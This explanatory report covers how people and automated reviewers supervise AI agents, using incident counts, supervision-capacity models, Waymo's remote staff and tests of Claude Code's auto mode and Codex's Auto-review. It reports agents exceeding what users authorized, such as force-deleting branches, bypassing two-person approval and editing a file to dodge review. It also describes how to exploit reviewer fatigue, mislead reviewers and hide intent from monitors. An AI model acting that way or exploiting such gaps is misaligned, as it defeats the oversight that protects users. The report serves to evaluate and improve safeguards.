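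Wang and colleagues drew their 695 incidents from two public databases and sorted them into 12 kinds of failure. They coded 453 incidents as low autonomy, meaning the user took part in each of the agent's contributions. In the other 242, the agent took the lead while the user delegated the task, approved proposals or observed.

All 12 kinds occurred at both levels, but they took different forms. With low autonomy, the agent often gave a wrong answer that a person could question before acting on it. With high autonomy, the agent had often already changed someone's files or accounts, and sometimes harmed people who had never used it. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the longer interval between points where a person is involved. That interval depends on how someone sets up the agent, so the same model can fail differently in two companies.

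Four of the 12 kinds concern what people can do once something has gone wrong. One incident can count under several.

| Kind of failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices the error before it affects later steps or other people | 114 | 38 |
| The failure is visible, but nobody has a real chance to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| Someone tries to stop the agent or take over, and fails | 25 | 17 |
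| The people affected can't undo or correct the result | 22 | 20 |

In 54 of the 242 high-autonomy incidents (22%), a person who was only watching would have been too late to prevent the failure. An approval step might have prevented some of these incidents. At a financial services firm, a request worded as routine administration led an agent to export 45,000 customer records, and the process did not require a person's approval first.

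An agent's permissions can also exempt it from approval steps. In December 2025, Amazon's Kiro agent was fixing a bug with an engineer's elevated permissions, which let it bypass the usual requirement that two people approve changes to live systems. It deleted and recreated an environment, and a cloud service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours.

These counts don't compare watched runs with unwatched ones. The high-autonomy group includes both users who approved a plan beforehand and users who only read a summary afterwards. High-autonomy incidents also come mostly from recent years, so some of the difference may reflect newer products or changes in what journalists cover.

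### What users noticed when agents damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers a narrower kind of failure in more detail. Of its 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm and 49 demonstrate an attack. The other 83 describe weaknesses without showing harm.

In the confirmed harms and attacks where we know whether the user noticed the damage, 83% of users noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% involved some permanent loss. These figures cover different subsets of reports, so we can't say exactly how many people noticed immediately and still lost data. But late discovery alone is unlikely to explain all the permanent losses.

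The 83% probably overstates how often people notice, because users don't report missing files they never discover. Security researchers reported the cases in which users remained unaware, typically after finding a way for an attacker to steal passwords or keys unseen.

Having a person watch could help with auto-approved actions, which were involved in 80 reports. It would do little about the uninformative prompts in 31 reports, because those users were already present and couldn't tell what the command would do.

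Failures in the software around the model contributed to 218 reported incidents, compared with 105 in which user review played a part. Both can contribute to the same incident. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

### Why incident reports can't give a rate

To measure how often watching prevents harm, researchers would need to know how many runs people watched, how many they left alone and how many harmful actions they stopped. Incident collections contain none of these totals, because people don't file reports when nothing goes wrong, and a user who refuses a dangerous command usually carries on working without reporting it.

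Any collection that records only failures omits the harm that watching prevented, so it can make watching look useless even when it works. In an invented example, agents attempt a harmful deletion in 1,000 watched runs and 100 unwatched ones. People stop 900 of the deletions in the watched runs and none in the unwatched runs. If every completed deletion led to a report, a database would contain 100 reports from each group, even though watching had prevented 90% of the deletions attempted in watched runs.

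Sorting the recorded failures by speed also can't show what proportion of all failures are fast or slow. A database deleted in nine seconds is more newsworthy than a spreadsheet error found months later, and many companies have little reason to publicize either.

Even public incidents are easy to miss. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 database records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, about 230 of the 2,775 records would belong in it.

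The two databases also overlap only partly. Wang and colleagues compared incidents with "agent" in the title, 20 from one database and 16 from the other, and found six in both. If each database had picked up incidents independently, this overlap would imply about 53 such incidents in total (20 × 16 ÷ 6), of which the two together recorded 30. The true total is likely to be higher, because both databases rely on media reports and so probably pick up the same prominent cases.

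Wang and colleagues recommend that incident databases record the agent's level of autonomy, the number of actions since the last human input, whether there was a checkpoint and whether anyone could undo the result. Those details would make it easier to judge whether a watcher could have acted in time. To calculate a rate, researchers would also need records from companies that run agents, including uneventful runs and commands that someone refused.

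## How many agents can one person supervise part of the time?

With intermittent supervision, one person can start several agents and attend to each only when it needs something. But a question that would take a minute to answer may wait half an hour while that person deals with the other agents. Robotics researchers worked on this problem long before anyone ran several coding agents at once.

### Fan-out

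Fan-out is an estimate of how many robots one person can operate effectively at the same time. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the person turns away, and interaction time, which is how long the person needs to get it working well again.

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

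An agent that runs for 20 minutes and then needs two minutes of attention has a 22-minute cycle. A person can fit 11 two-minute interventions into that cycle, so the fan-out is 11 (20 ÷ 2 + 1). The "+ 1" is the agent the person is dealing with while the other ten run.

A supervisor may need only two minutes to read and answer an agent's question, but after dealing with another agent, they must first work out what this one is doing and how far it has got. Olsen and Goodrich call this context acquisition and consider it probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. If it takes five minutes each time, an intervention takes seven, and fan-out drops to about 4 (20 ÷ 7 + 1 = 3.9). Agents that could run twice as long on their own would raise it to 6.7. Cutting context acquisition to one minute would instead raise it to 7.7, so a good summary of an agent's work can increase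 fan-out more than doubling the time it can run alone.

These figures are for someone who does nothing but supervise agents. Each agent takes seven minutes out of every 27, or 26% of the person's time, so someone who can spare a quarter of the day can supervise about one.

Neglect time ends when an agent's work falls below an acceptable standard, which can happen before the agent stops to ask for help. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot can appear to make rapid progress while heading into a dead end. If an agent makes a wrong assumption after five minutes and keeps working for another 15, its neglect time is five minutes and the fan-out is only 1.7. The supervisor may not find this out until the run is over.

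### When several agents need help at once

The formula assumes that agents take turns, but two of them will sometimes need help at the same moment. The table shows how this affects the example with seven-minute interventions. It uses a standard queueing model in which the lengths of runs and interventions vary randomly around their averages, and an agent that needs help stays idle until the person has dealt with it.

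| Agents | Average wait for attention | Agents working at any moment | Share of the person's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.7 | 26% |
| 2 | 1.8 minutes | 1.4 | 49% |
| 3 | 4.3 minutes | 1.9 | 67% |
| 4 | 7.6 minutes | 2.3 | 81% |
| 6 | 17 minutes | 2.7 | 96% |
| 11 | 50 minutes | 2.9 | Almost 100% |

A person supervising four agents is free about a fifth of the time, but a request still waits 7.6 minutes on average because requests often arrive close together. Going from six agents to 11 triples the wait and barely increases the amount of work done.

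*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) adds waiting time to the interaction time in the fan-out formula. With three agents and a wait of 4.3 minutes, the fan-out is 2.8 (20 ÷ 11.3 + 1), so three agents is roughly the limit in this example.

They also tested how twelve people handled four simulated drones at once. The participants directed attacks on air defences and changed the plan when something unexpected happened. On average, drones waited 35 seconds because the operator was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds because the operator hadn't realized they needed attention. Including all the waiting reduced the predicted capacity by between 36% and 67%, depending on how much help the software gave. The smallest reduction came with software that armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

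More help didn't always shorten the waits. One version of the software warned of busy periods ahead and suggested how to avoid them. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones, and requests piled up. Only three people used each version, so the comparison between versions is tentative. An AI agent can send an alert when it needs input, which should keep some requests from waiting unnoticed, but this won't help when the agent fails to detect its own mistake.

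### When an agent should ask

An agent with a question can keep working while it waits for an answer. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that can work on other parts of the task or look for the answer themselves.

Each agent in the model lacks one piece of information, such as the longest delivery time that a purchasing manager will accept. The information may be in old orders, or only the manager may know it. In each period, the agent can search those records, do work that doesn't depend on the answer, or wait. It can also send the manager a question, carry on while the question is pending, and withdraw it if a search succeeds. The manager is available in each period with a fixed probability and answers at most one question at a time. Software that coordinates all the agents tries to minimize the total penalty for delays, searches, interruptions and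 answers.

One example shows when an agent with a question pending and no other work should keep searching for the answer itself. Each period of delay costs 1, an answer from the manager costs 1 and a search costs 0.1. The manager is available half the time, so the agent can expect to wait two periods. A successful search saves the two periods of delay and the manager's answer, a total of 3, so a search is worthwhile if its chance of success is above one in 30.

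There is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and if they do, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. The first search therefore has a 30% chance of success. Each failure makes it more likely that the answer isn't in the records, so the next search's chance of success falls to 4.3% after four failures and 2.2% after five. The agent should give up after the fifth failure.

An agent with other work to do may need to ask its manager sooner than an agent with none. In another example, the records have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and one search will show whether they do. An agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if the search fails. An agent with one period of other work left should ask immediately, because the manager may answer while it works, whereas a search would delay that work. Asking immediately raises the probability that the manager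 will have to answer, from 50% to 75%.

Letting agents withdraw their questions can have the same effect. An agent that has to stop searching once it asks has a reason to put off asking. With the same costs, the chance of a human answer again rises from 50% to 75% when withdrawal is allowed, but the total cost falls slightly, from 3.60 to 3.55. An organization that judges its agents by how few questions they ask could therefore end up with slower work and higher costs.

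### Which question to answer first

Wang, Liu and Wang prove that no rule for scoring each task on its own will always put a supervisor's waiting questions in the best order. Their proof uses an example with three tasks and a person who is always available.

Task A is urgent, and a search has a 75% chance of finding its answer. Task B is less urgent, and its search has a 10% chance. Task C is the least urgent, and only the person can answer it. When only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first. When C is waiting too, the person should answer B first, even though A and B haven't changed, because the search for A will probably succeed in the meantime and leave the person free for C.

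Finding the exact best order becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows. Wang, Liu and Wang therefore propose a method that solves the problem for each pair of tasks and calculates how much sharing one person adds to the pair's cost. It sums these added costs to estimate how each decision would affect the whole group. In 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, the method's cost was on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible. Its cost was 18% lower than that of always asking about the most urgent task first, and 29% lower than that of having every agent finish its other work, search once and then ask.

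Coordination helps more as the number of tasks grows. The method saved 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48, compared with a version that ignores the sharing.

Another test of the method used real language-model agents that chose suppliers, but a script played the human. When the human was available a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, coordination saved an average of 11.2% compared with the version that ignores sharing. The agents searched more and asked three questions instead of four for each group of four tasks. The savings varied widely across the ten groups tested. When the human was always available and searches were expensive, coordination saved nothing.

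The model can't show how many agents a person can handle, because it leaves out much of what makes supervision hard. In the model, every answer is correct and takes one period, however long the person has been away from the task, agents never guess, and nobody gets tired. The person's availability is also random from one period to the next, whereas people tend to answer several questions in one sitting. Wang, Liu and Wang suggest that agents should have their questions ready when such a session begins, which fits the argument for fixed handover times.

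### A reviewer who gets tired

Turan's simulation of approvals also accounts for fatigue, because a careless answer is a greater danger there than a late one. Software called a guard gives each of an agent's actions a risk score, escalates those above a threshold to a human reviewer, and lets the others go ahead.

The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, called the capacity. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is 60% reliable at the 45th review and 20% reliable from the 65th.

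Turan wrote and labelled 125 test actions, many of them deliberately ambiguous or disguised. The guard could catch every dangerous action in this set only by also escalating almost every safe one. The safest escalation threshold was an intermediate one, because a higher threshold let dangerous actions past the guard and a lower one sent the reviewer so many requests that the reviewer let dangerous actions through.

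| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to real reviewers. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, whereas Mackworth's observers recovered fully after half an hour's rest, so someone who reviews in short sessions might start each one with fresh capacity. The table suggests that improving the reviewer's capacity matters more than finding the best threshold. Even at the safest setting, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 lets through more of the dangerous actions than one with a capacity of 50 who has to review everything.

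An attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. Turan compared a guard that escalates 88% of routine actions with a fatigue-aware one that escalates 26%, for a reviewer with a capacity of 25 requests. After 50 harmless actions, the first guard has sent 44 requests, and the reviewer approves the malicious action 40% of the time. The second has sent only 13, and the attack always fails. If the attacker sends more, the attack starts to work against the second guard after about 100 harmless actions, and by 250 it succeeds about 80% of the time against either guard. The comparison also favors the fatigue-aware guard, because its perfect result after 50 actions depends on it always escalating the malicious action.

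Reviewers may also disagree about which actions are risky. Turan explored this by having a language model label the 125 actions in three roles: cautious, pragmatic and strict about compliance. The pragmatic role labelled 87 actions safe, and the cautious role only 45. Agreement among the three roles, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. No people took part, so this figure measures how much the instructions changed the model's judgement, not how much human reviewers disagree. If a team's reviewers did differ this much, its protection would depend on who was on duty.

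### Waymo's remote staff

Waymo's robotaxis are a large-scale example of intermittent supervision. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, the company explained that its remote staff don't watch particular cars. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, and software assigns the request to an available person with the right training. That person answers and returns to the pool, usually within seconds.

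Staff may check whether a car is clean or occupied, give information about a scene, or suggest a path around an obstacle. They can't steer, and the car can reject their suggestions. A specialist team handles collisions and can prompt a stopped car to move onto the hard shoulder at 2 mph, but Waymo had used that tool only in training. The car doesn't catch every mistake that remote staff make. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that federal investigators found a Waymo car had relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended.

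While the car waits for an answer, it remains in control and keeps trying to resolve the question. Waymo reports that cars resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone answers, which makes these requests much like the withdrawn questions in Wang, Liu and Wang's model. But in some situations the car stays where it is until a person responds.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote staff are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per person, counting cars that are parked or charging. Waymo treats its formal staffing ratio as confidential. By the fan-out formula, 43 vehicles per person requires a neglect time 42 times as long as the interaction time. If each answer took 30 seconds, a car could need help only about once every 21 minutes, even if staff never paused. Nobody outside the company can check whether the real figures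 leave staff any spare time, because all seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their staff help the cars.

### When the traffic lights went out

The number of cars one person can supervise on an ordinary day depends on the cars needing help at different times. On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed.

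Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that traffic signals began failing around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests to staff rose far above their usual level, and staff took longer to respond. Some cars waited at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so the total overstates how many cars were waiting for an answer. But waiting cars could do serious harm. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three cars got in the way of emergency services and that one ambulance lost 40 minutes.

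The backlog also delayed city dispatchers, who called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and in one case waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Some robotaxis were blocking others. Stanford CIS, the university's Center for Internet and Society, points out that staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. This resembles the problem with tasks A, B and C, because the right car to help first depends on which others are stuck.

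Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The cars' caution also contributed. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so requests at even a small share of them could overwhelm the staff.

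If 43 cars needed help from one person at the same moment and each answer took 30 seconds, the last car would wait 21 minutes. With two people answering, it would still wait more than ten minutes.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. In effect, one human judgement about the area replaces many judgements about single intersections. This also means that fewer people look at each crossing on a day when the streets are unusually dangerous. Waymo does not say how often its staff told a car not to proceed, so it is unclear how much protection the change removes.

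Zoox, another robotaxi company, makes fewer cars available to the public when its remote staff are overloaded. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, requires its trucks to stay safe if nobody answers, for example by leaving the motorway.

Software agents can also ask for help all at once. If 30 agents use the same database and its password expires, all 30 may report a problem within a minute. The software could group these requests so that the supervisor only has to answer once. It could also follow Zoox's example and stop starting new agents while the queue is long. Without either measure, a supervisor who can comfortably handle three agents on a normal afternoon may have to open 30 separate conversations, with an urgent, unrelated question among them.

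## Can software do the approving?

An automated reviewer doesn't get tired and can answer many requests at any hour. Claude Code's auto mode also blocked far more dangerous commands than Anthropic's 1,053 testers refused. But its miss rate has ranged from about 6% to 81% across tests, so anyone planning to rely on it overnight needs to know what each test measured.

### How auto mode reviews an action

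The design that Anthropic published in March 2026 handles actions in three ways. Tools that can't change anything, such as those that read files or search text, are on a fixed list and run immediately. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because people can inspect and reverse them through version control, which stores earlier versions of each file. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and attempts to start another agent.

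The reviewer is a language model that makes up to two checks. In the first, quick check, it answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it finds nothing wrong, the action runs. Otherwise, the model rereads the same material and reasons step by step before it decides. Most actions pass the quick check, so Claude Code uses the slower, more expensive reasoning only for the doubtful ones.

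Both checks use the same criteria. The model compares the action with more than twenty rules, including rules against destroying data, sending it outside the organization, turning off logs and changing other people's work. It then considers whether an exception applies and whether the user authorized the action.

In a case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on a shared server, picked those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Auto mode would block the deletion because the request was vague, the command was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

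Separate software scans the web pages, files and command output the agent is about to read. If it finds text that looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, it adds a warning before the agent sees the content. It doesn't remove the text, so the agent may still follow a hidden instruction. The reviewer then has a chance to block the resulting action.

An agent can also delegate part of a job to a second agent. The reviewer checks the assignment beforehand, because the assignment will look like a request from the user in the second agent's session. When the second agent finishes, the reviewer examines its work and adds a warning to the second agent's report if something looks wrong.

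### What the reviewer doesn't see

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Claude Code removes the agent's explanations and the tool results. An agent about to delete a folder might write that the user had implicitly approved the deletion, and a reviewer that read this could accept it. Removing tool results keeps out hostile web pages and files, which could contain instructions aimed at the reviewer.

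Anthropic varied what the reviewer could see and tested it on overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but does more than the user authorized. The reviewer did worse when it also read the agent's messages and the tool results. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some actions the user had plainly requested.

The drawback is that the reviewer can't check where a detail came from. If an agent cancels "job abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list of the user's jobs or made it up.

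Anthropic has since given the reviewer some of the missing context. The reviewer now reads the project's standing instructions, according to Anthropic's current documentation. Claude Code also checks for work not yet saved to version control before a command that could discard it, and passes the result to the reviewer. The default reviewing model has changed from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5.

### What the March figures measured

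A reviewer makes a false positive error when it blocks a harmless action and a false negative error when it allows a dangerous one.

false positive rate = harmless actions blocked ÷ all harmless actions

false negative rate = dangerous actions allowed ÷ all dangerous actions

Anthropic measured these rates on three sets of actions.

| Actions tested | Error measured | Quick check alone | Full review |
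|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions | Blocked by mistake | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning check makes the reviewer more lenient towards both harmless and dangerous actions. For every 10,000 harmless actions, the quick check flags 850 and the reasoning check clears 810 of them. For every 100 overeager actions, the quick check misses about seven and the reasoning check then clears another ten. So the quick check had flagged more than half of the overeager actions that get through.

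The 17% is about nine misses out of 52, and the true rate for such actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic had few cases because it needed real sessions in which Claude attempted something dangerous and an employee refused it or someone flagged it later. The sample can't include dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and those may also be harder for the reviewer to recognize.

Even with a 0.4% false positive rate, a software reviewer can block more harmless actions than dangerous ones. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, 10,000 actions include ten dangerous ones. The reviewer blocks about eight of those and 40 harmless actions, so five out of six blocks are mistakes. After a mistaken block, the agent usually only has to retry, but the number of blocks is a poor measure of how much danger the reviewer prevents.

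Gusto's sessions contain a block 10% of the time, which Anthropic cites as evidence that auto mode is useful. But false positives alone could produce that figure. If a typical session sent 26 harmless actions to the reviewer, a 0.4% false positive rate would block at least one action in 9.9% of sessions (1 − 0.996²⁶).

### When consent covers less than the action

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent might try a force-push, which can overwrite the code's shared history. The request and the action concern the same pull request, but the user never agreed to overwrite anything. The reviewer could also mistake approval of an earlier action for permission to repeat it.

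An attentive user could clear up this ambiguity by answering a question. In an unattended run, the reviewer has to infer the limits of the user's consent from messages written hours earlier, perhaps before the user knew a force-push would come up.

Anthropic reported in March that it had found no rewording of the reviewer's instructions that fixed the problem without unacceptable trade-offs. Under Anthropic's current rules, a user who wants to clear a block has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" isn't enough without the name of the branch. One approval normally covers one action. Some blocks, including those on sending secrets outside the organization, remain in place even if the user objects. Anthropic's August results don't include a repeat of the March test on real overeager actions, so it is unclear how much these changes have helped.

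Approval still depends heavily on what the user says. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for agents, prompted Claude Code to propose particular tool calls. When the instruction came from the system prompt, which developers use for standing instructions, auto mode blocked some of the calls. When the user gave the same instruction, auto mode allowed every call presented to it. A user who pastes in instructions from a website without reading them closely could therefore authorize something they never considered.

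### Real sessions and synthetic attacks

The best evidence from real use is Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions from May and June 2026, on accounts that had opted in to data use. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of the harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was graded 7 or higher, such as deleting rows from a live database. According to Anthropic, auto mode also did better at every other severity level tested.

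The comparison covers only sessions that a safety system had flagged. That system may also flag sessions in which auto mode stops an agent from doing something dangerous. Such sessions would increase the number of flagged auto mode sessions without adding any harm, so the percentage could fall even if auto mode sessions caused just as much harm overall. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to publish the share of all sessions in each mode that were harmful.

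Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to test auto mode against deliberate attacks. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then improved the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Across all the attacks, the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

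Anthropic had never seen some of Apollo's attacks. Of these, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught, so the improvement extended beyond the examples Apollo had shared. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% isn't an estimate of how often auto mode misses dangerous actions in ordinary work.

### A test with ambiguous requests

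The highest miss rate comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test from April 2026. Ji, Li and colleagues wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as deleting old files or cancelling jobs on a shared computer cluster. They varied how vague each request was, how many items it covered and how much was at stake. For every request, they decided beforehand which items the agent was allowed to touch. For example, a user who asked to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" had authorized the agent to cancel job-dev-4812-a but not job-dev-4812-s.

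The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something.

| Actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by auto mode | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| File edits that skipped review | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |
| All | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

The file edits expose a gap in the design. In the simulated cluster, the list of jobs was a file in the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command to cancel a job, it edited the list instead. Auto mode could have blocked the command, but it never reviewed the edit, even though the edit had the same effect. Claude Code still lets most edits inside the project folder skip review, except for certain protected files.

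This gap explains only part of the difference from Anthropic's 17% miss rate, because auto mode also missed 70% of the unsafe actions it did review. It blocked 30% of the unsafe actions and 32% of the safe ones, so it was no better than chance at telling them apart. In Anthropic's March test, it blocked 83% of overeager actions and 0.4% of ordinary ones, which corresponds to a d′ of about 3.6, where 0 is chance.

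Both results can be right because the tests posed different problems. Anthropic compared actions that someone had noticed were wrong with everyday work, much of which looks nothing like a dangerous command, while Ji and colleagues compared right and wrong versions of the same command. The reviewer would have to see the list of jobs to know whether job-dev-4812-s belongs to the user, but Claude Code removes such results from what the reviewer sees. This choice, whose drawback Anthropic had acknowledged, probably explains much of the 70%.

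Auto mode's reviewer blocked more actions when the stakes were higher, but it was no more accurate. When a request concerned high-impact systems, it blocked 25% of unsafe actions, up from 12%, but also 35% of safe ones, up from 9%.

Both 17% and 81% are poor estimates for a particular company's work. More than half of the actions in the independent test were unsafe, the tools were simulated, and the reviewer has changed since April. But a company whose agents handle many similarly named records can expect a miss rate well above 17%. Auto mode provided little protection in the test. The agent safely completed 32.8% of requests with it and 29.7% with checks bypassed, a difference of four requests out of 128.

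### Harm hidden behind an ordinary command

A command may also do something that neither the user nor the reviewer can see in its text. For example, `make clean && make` cleans up and rebuilds a project by following instructions in a file called a Makefile. Depending on those instructions, the cleanup could delete temporary files or the source code. If the agent wrote the Makefile during the session, auto mode's reviewer can take its contents into account. If the file was already there, the reviewer may see only the command.

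In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) created 102 tasks in which an ordinary command runs a harmful tool, and paired each with a harmless version that has the same request and command. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. When they replaced auto mode's reviewer with their own system, Caper, and changed nothing else, the figure fell to 6.9%.

Caper runs each command before deciding whether to allow it:

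1. It saves a snapshot of the isolated environment in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network turned off and holds back the output.
3. It gives a second model a short report of the effects, including changed files, secrets that the command read and attempted connections.
4. If the model allows the command, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. If it blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

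The report of each command's observed effects helped the reviewer tell safe commands from dangerous ones. With it, the model stopped the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0% of the harmless twins. When the same model had to predict the effects instead, it prevented slightly more harm but blocked 61.8% of the twins.

Wu and colleagues also ran 682 tasks from another collection, which covers a wider range of harms. With auto mode, 14.8% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 10.0% with Caper. An agent with no approval step caused harm in 19.7%, but it ran in a different program, so that comparison is less exact. Wu and colleagues used a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent and an OpenAI model as the reviewer, even when they tested auto mode. The results show the value of seeing a command's effects, but they don't measure how auto mode performs with Anthropic's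 models.

Caper lets the system undo a command until the reviewer has decided, which removes the need to react within seconds. This works only for changes inside the environment. Caper can't recall an email or a payment, so it has to keep the command from reaching outside services during the trial run. An attacker could also write a program that detects the trial run or delays its harm until it ends.

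### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the automated reviewer checks only requests to go beyond those limits, so anything the sandbox permits runs without review.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most actions except reads and edits inside the project folder | Requests to cross the sandbox's limits |
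| Agent's messages and tool results | Removed in the published design | Included, but not the agent's hidden reasoning |
| Looking up missing facts | Claude Code supplies some, such as unsaved work | The reviewer can make read-only checks, but rarely does |
| Repeated blocks in an unattended run | The agent keeps working | The turn ends after three in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews |

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the workload with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. The sandbox permitted 9,280, and the automated reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals and stopped to ask the user about the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

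In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. Anthropic's auto mode caught 83% in March, but Anthropic used real cases, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Trębacz and colleagues also found ways to mislead the reviewer, and they warn that it doesn't protect against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer never checks. Detecting this requires other kinds of monitoring. In March, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, found vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published in October, reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring.

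Users can also turn these protections off. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted by Willison (2026), said this happened most often when users had given Codex full access, with neither the sandbox nor Auto-review turned on.

### Comparing resistance to prompt injection

Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to compare how well the two products resist prompt injection. Trajectory Labs prepared 72 scenarios and ran each ten times. Anthropic reports the following success rates.

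| Setup | With automated review | With full access and no review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

Claude Code did better mainly because almost every attack failed against the Claude models even without a reviewer. If the 0.09% covers 720 attempts on each of the three models, that is about two successful attacks out of 2,160, so auto mode had only about two to stop. Auto-review had many more to stop, and reduced successful attacks by 69%.

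Several details may have affected the comparison. Trajectory Labs had refined the attacks against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, and used its own browser connection, without the safeguards in either company's browser extension. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. The ten runs of each scenario repeat the same attack, so the uncertainty depends on the number of scenarios. With no successes in 72 scenarios, up to about 4% of new scenarios of the same kind could plausibly succeed.

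### Errors that agent and reviewer share

How much harm gets past an automated reviewer depends on which mistakes the agent makes:

harmful actions that go ahead = harmful actions the agent proposes × share of those that the reviewer misses

Researchers can measure how well a reviewer recognizes danger by writing dangerous commands themselves, but a capable agent might never propose those commands. An agent usually proposes a harmful command because something about the situation made the command look acceptable, and a reviewer built on a similar model may make the same mistake. In auto mode, one Claude model reviews another by default, and in Ji and colleagues' test, the agent and reviewer were both Sonnet 4.6.

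Suppose an agent proposes 100 harmful actions in a year. Ninety are careless slips, and the reviewer misses 5% of them. The other ten come from a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares, so it misses them all. On average, 14.5 harmful actions go ahead. Adding a second reviewer that shares the misunderstanding but errs independently on the slips reduces this only to about 10.2. If the second reviewer had the same overall miss rate but its errors were independent of the first's on all 100 actions, the total would fall to about two.

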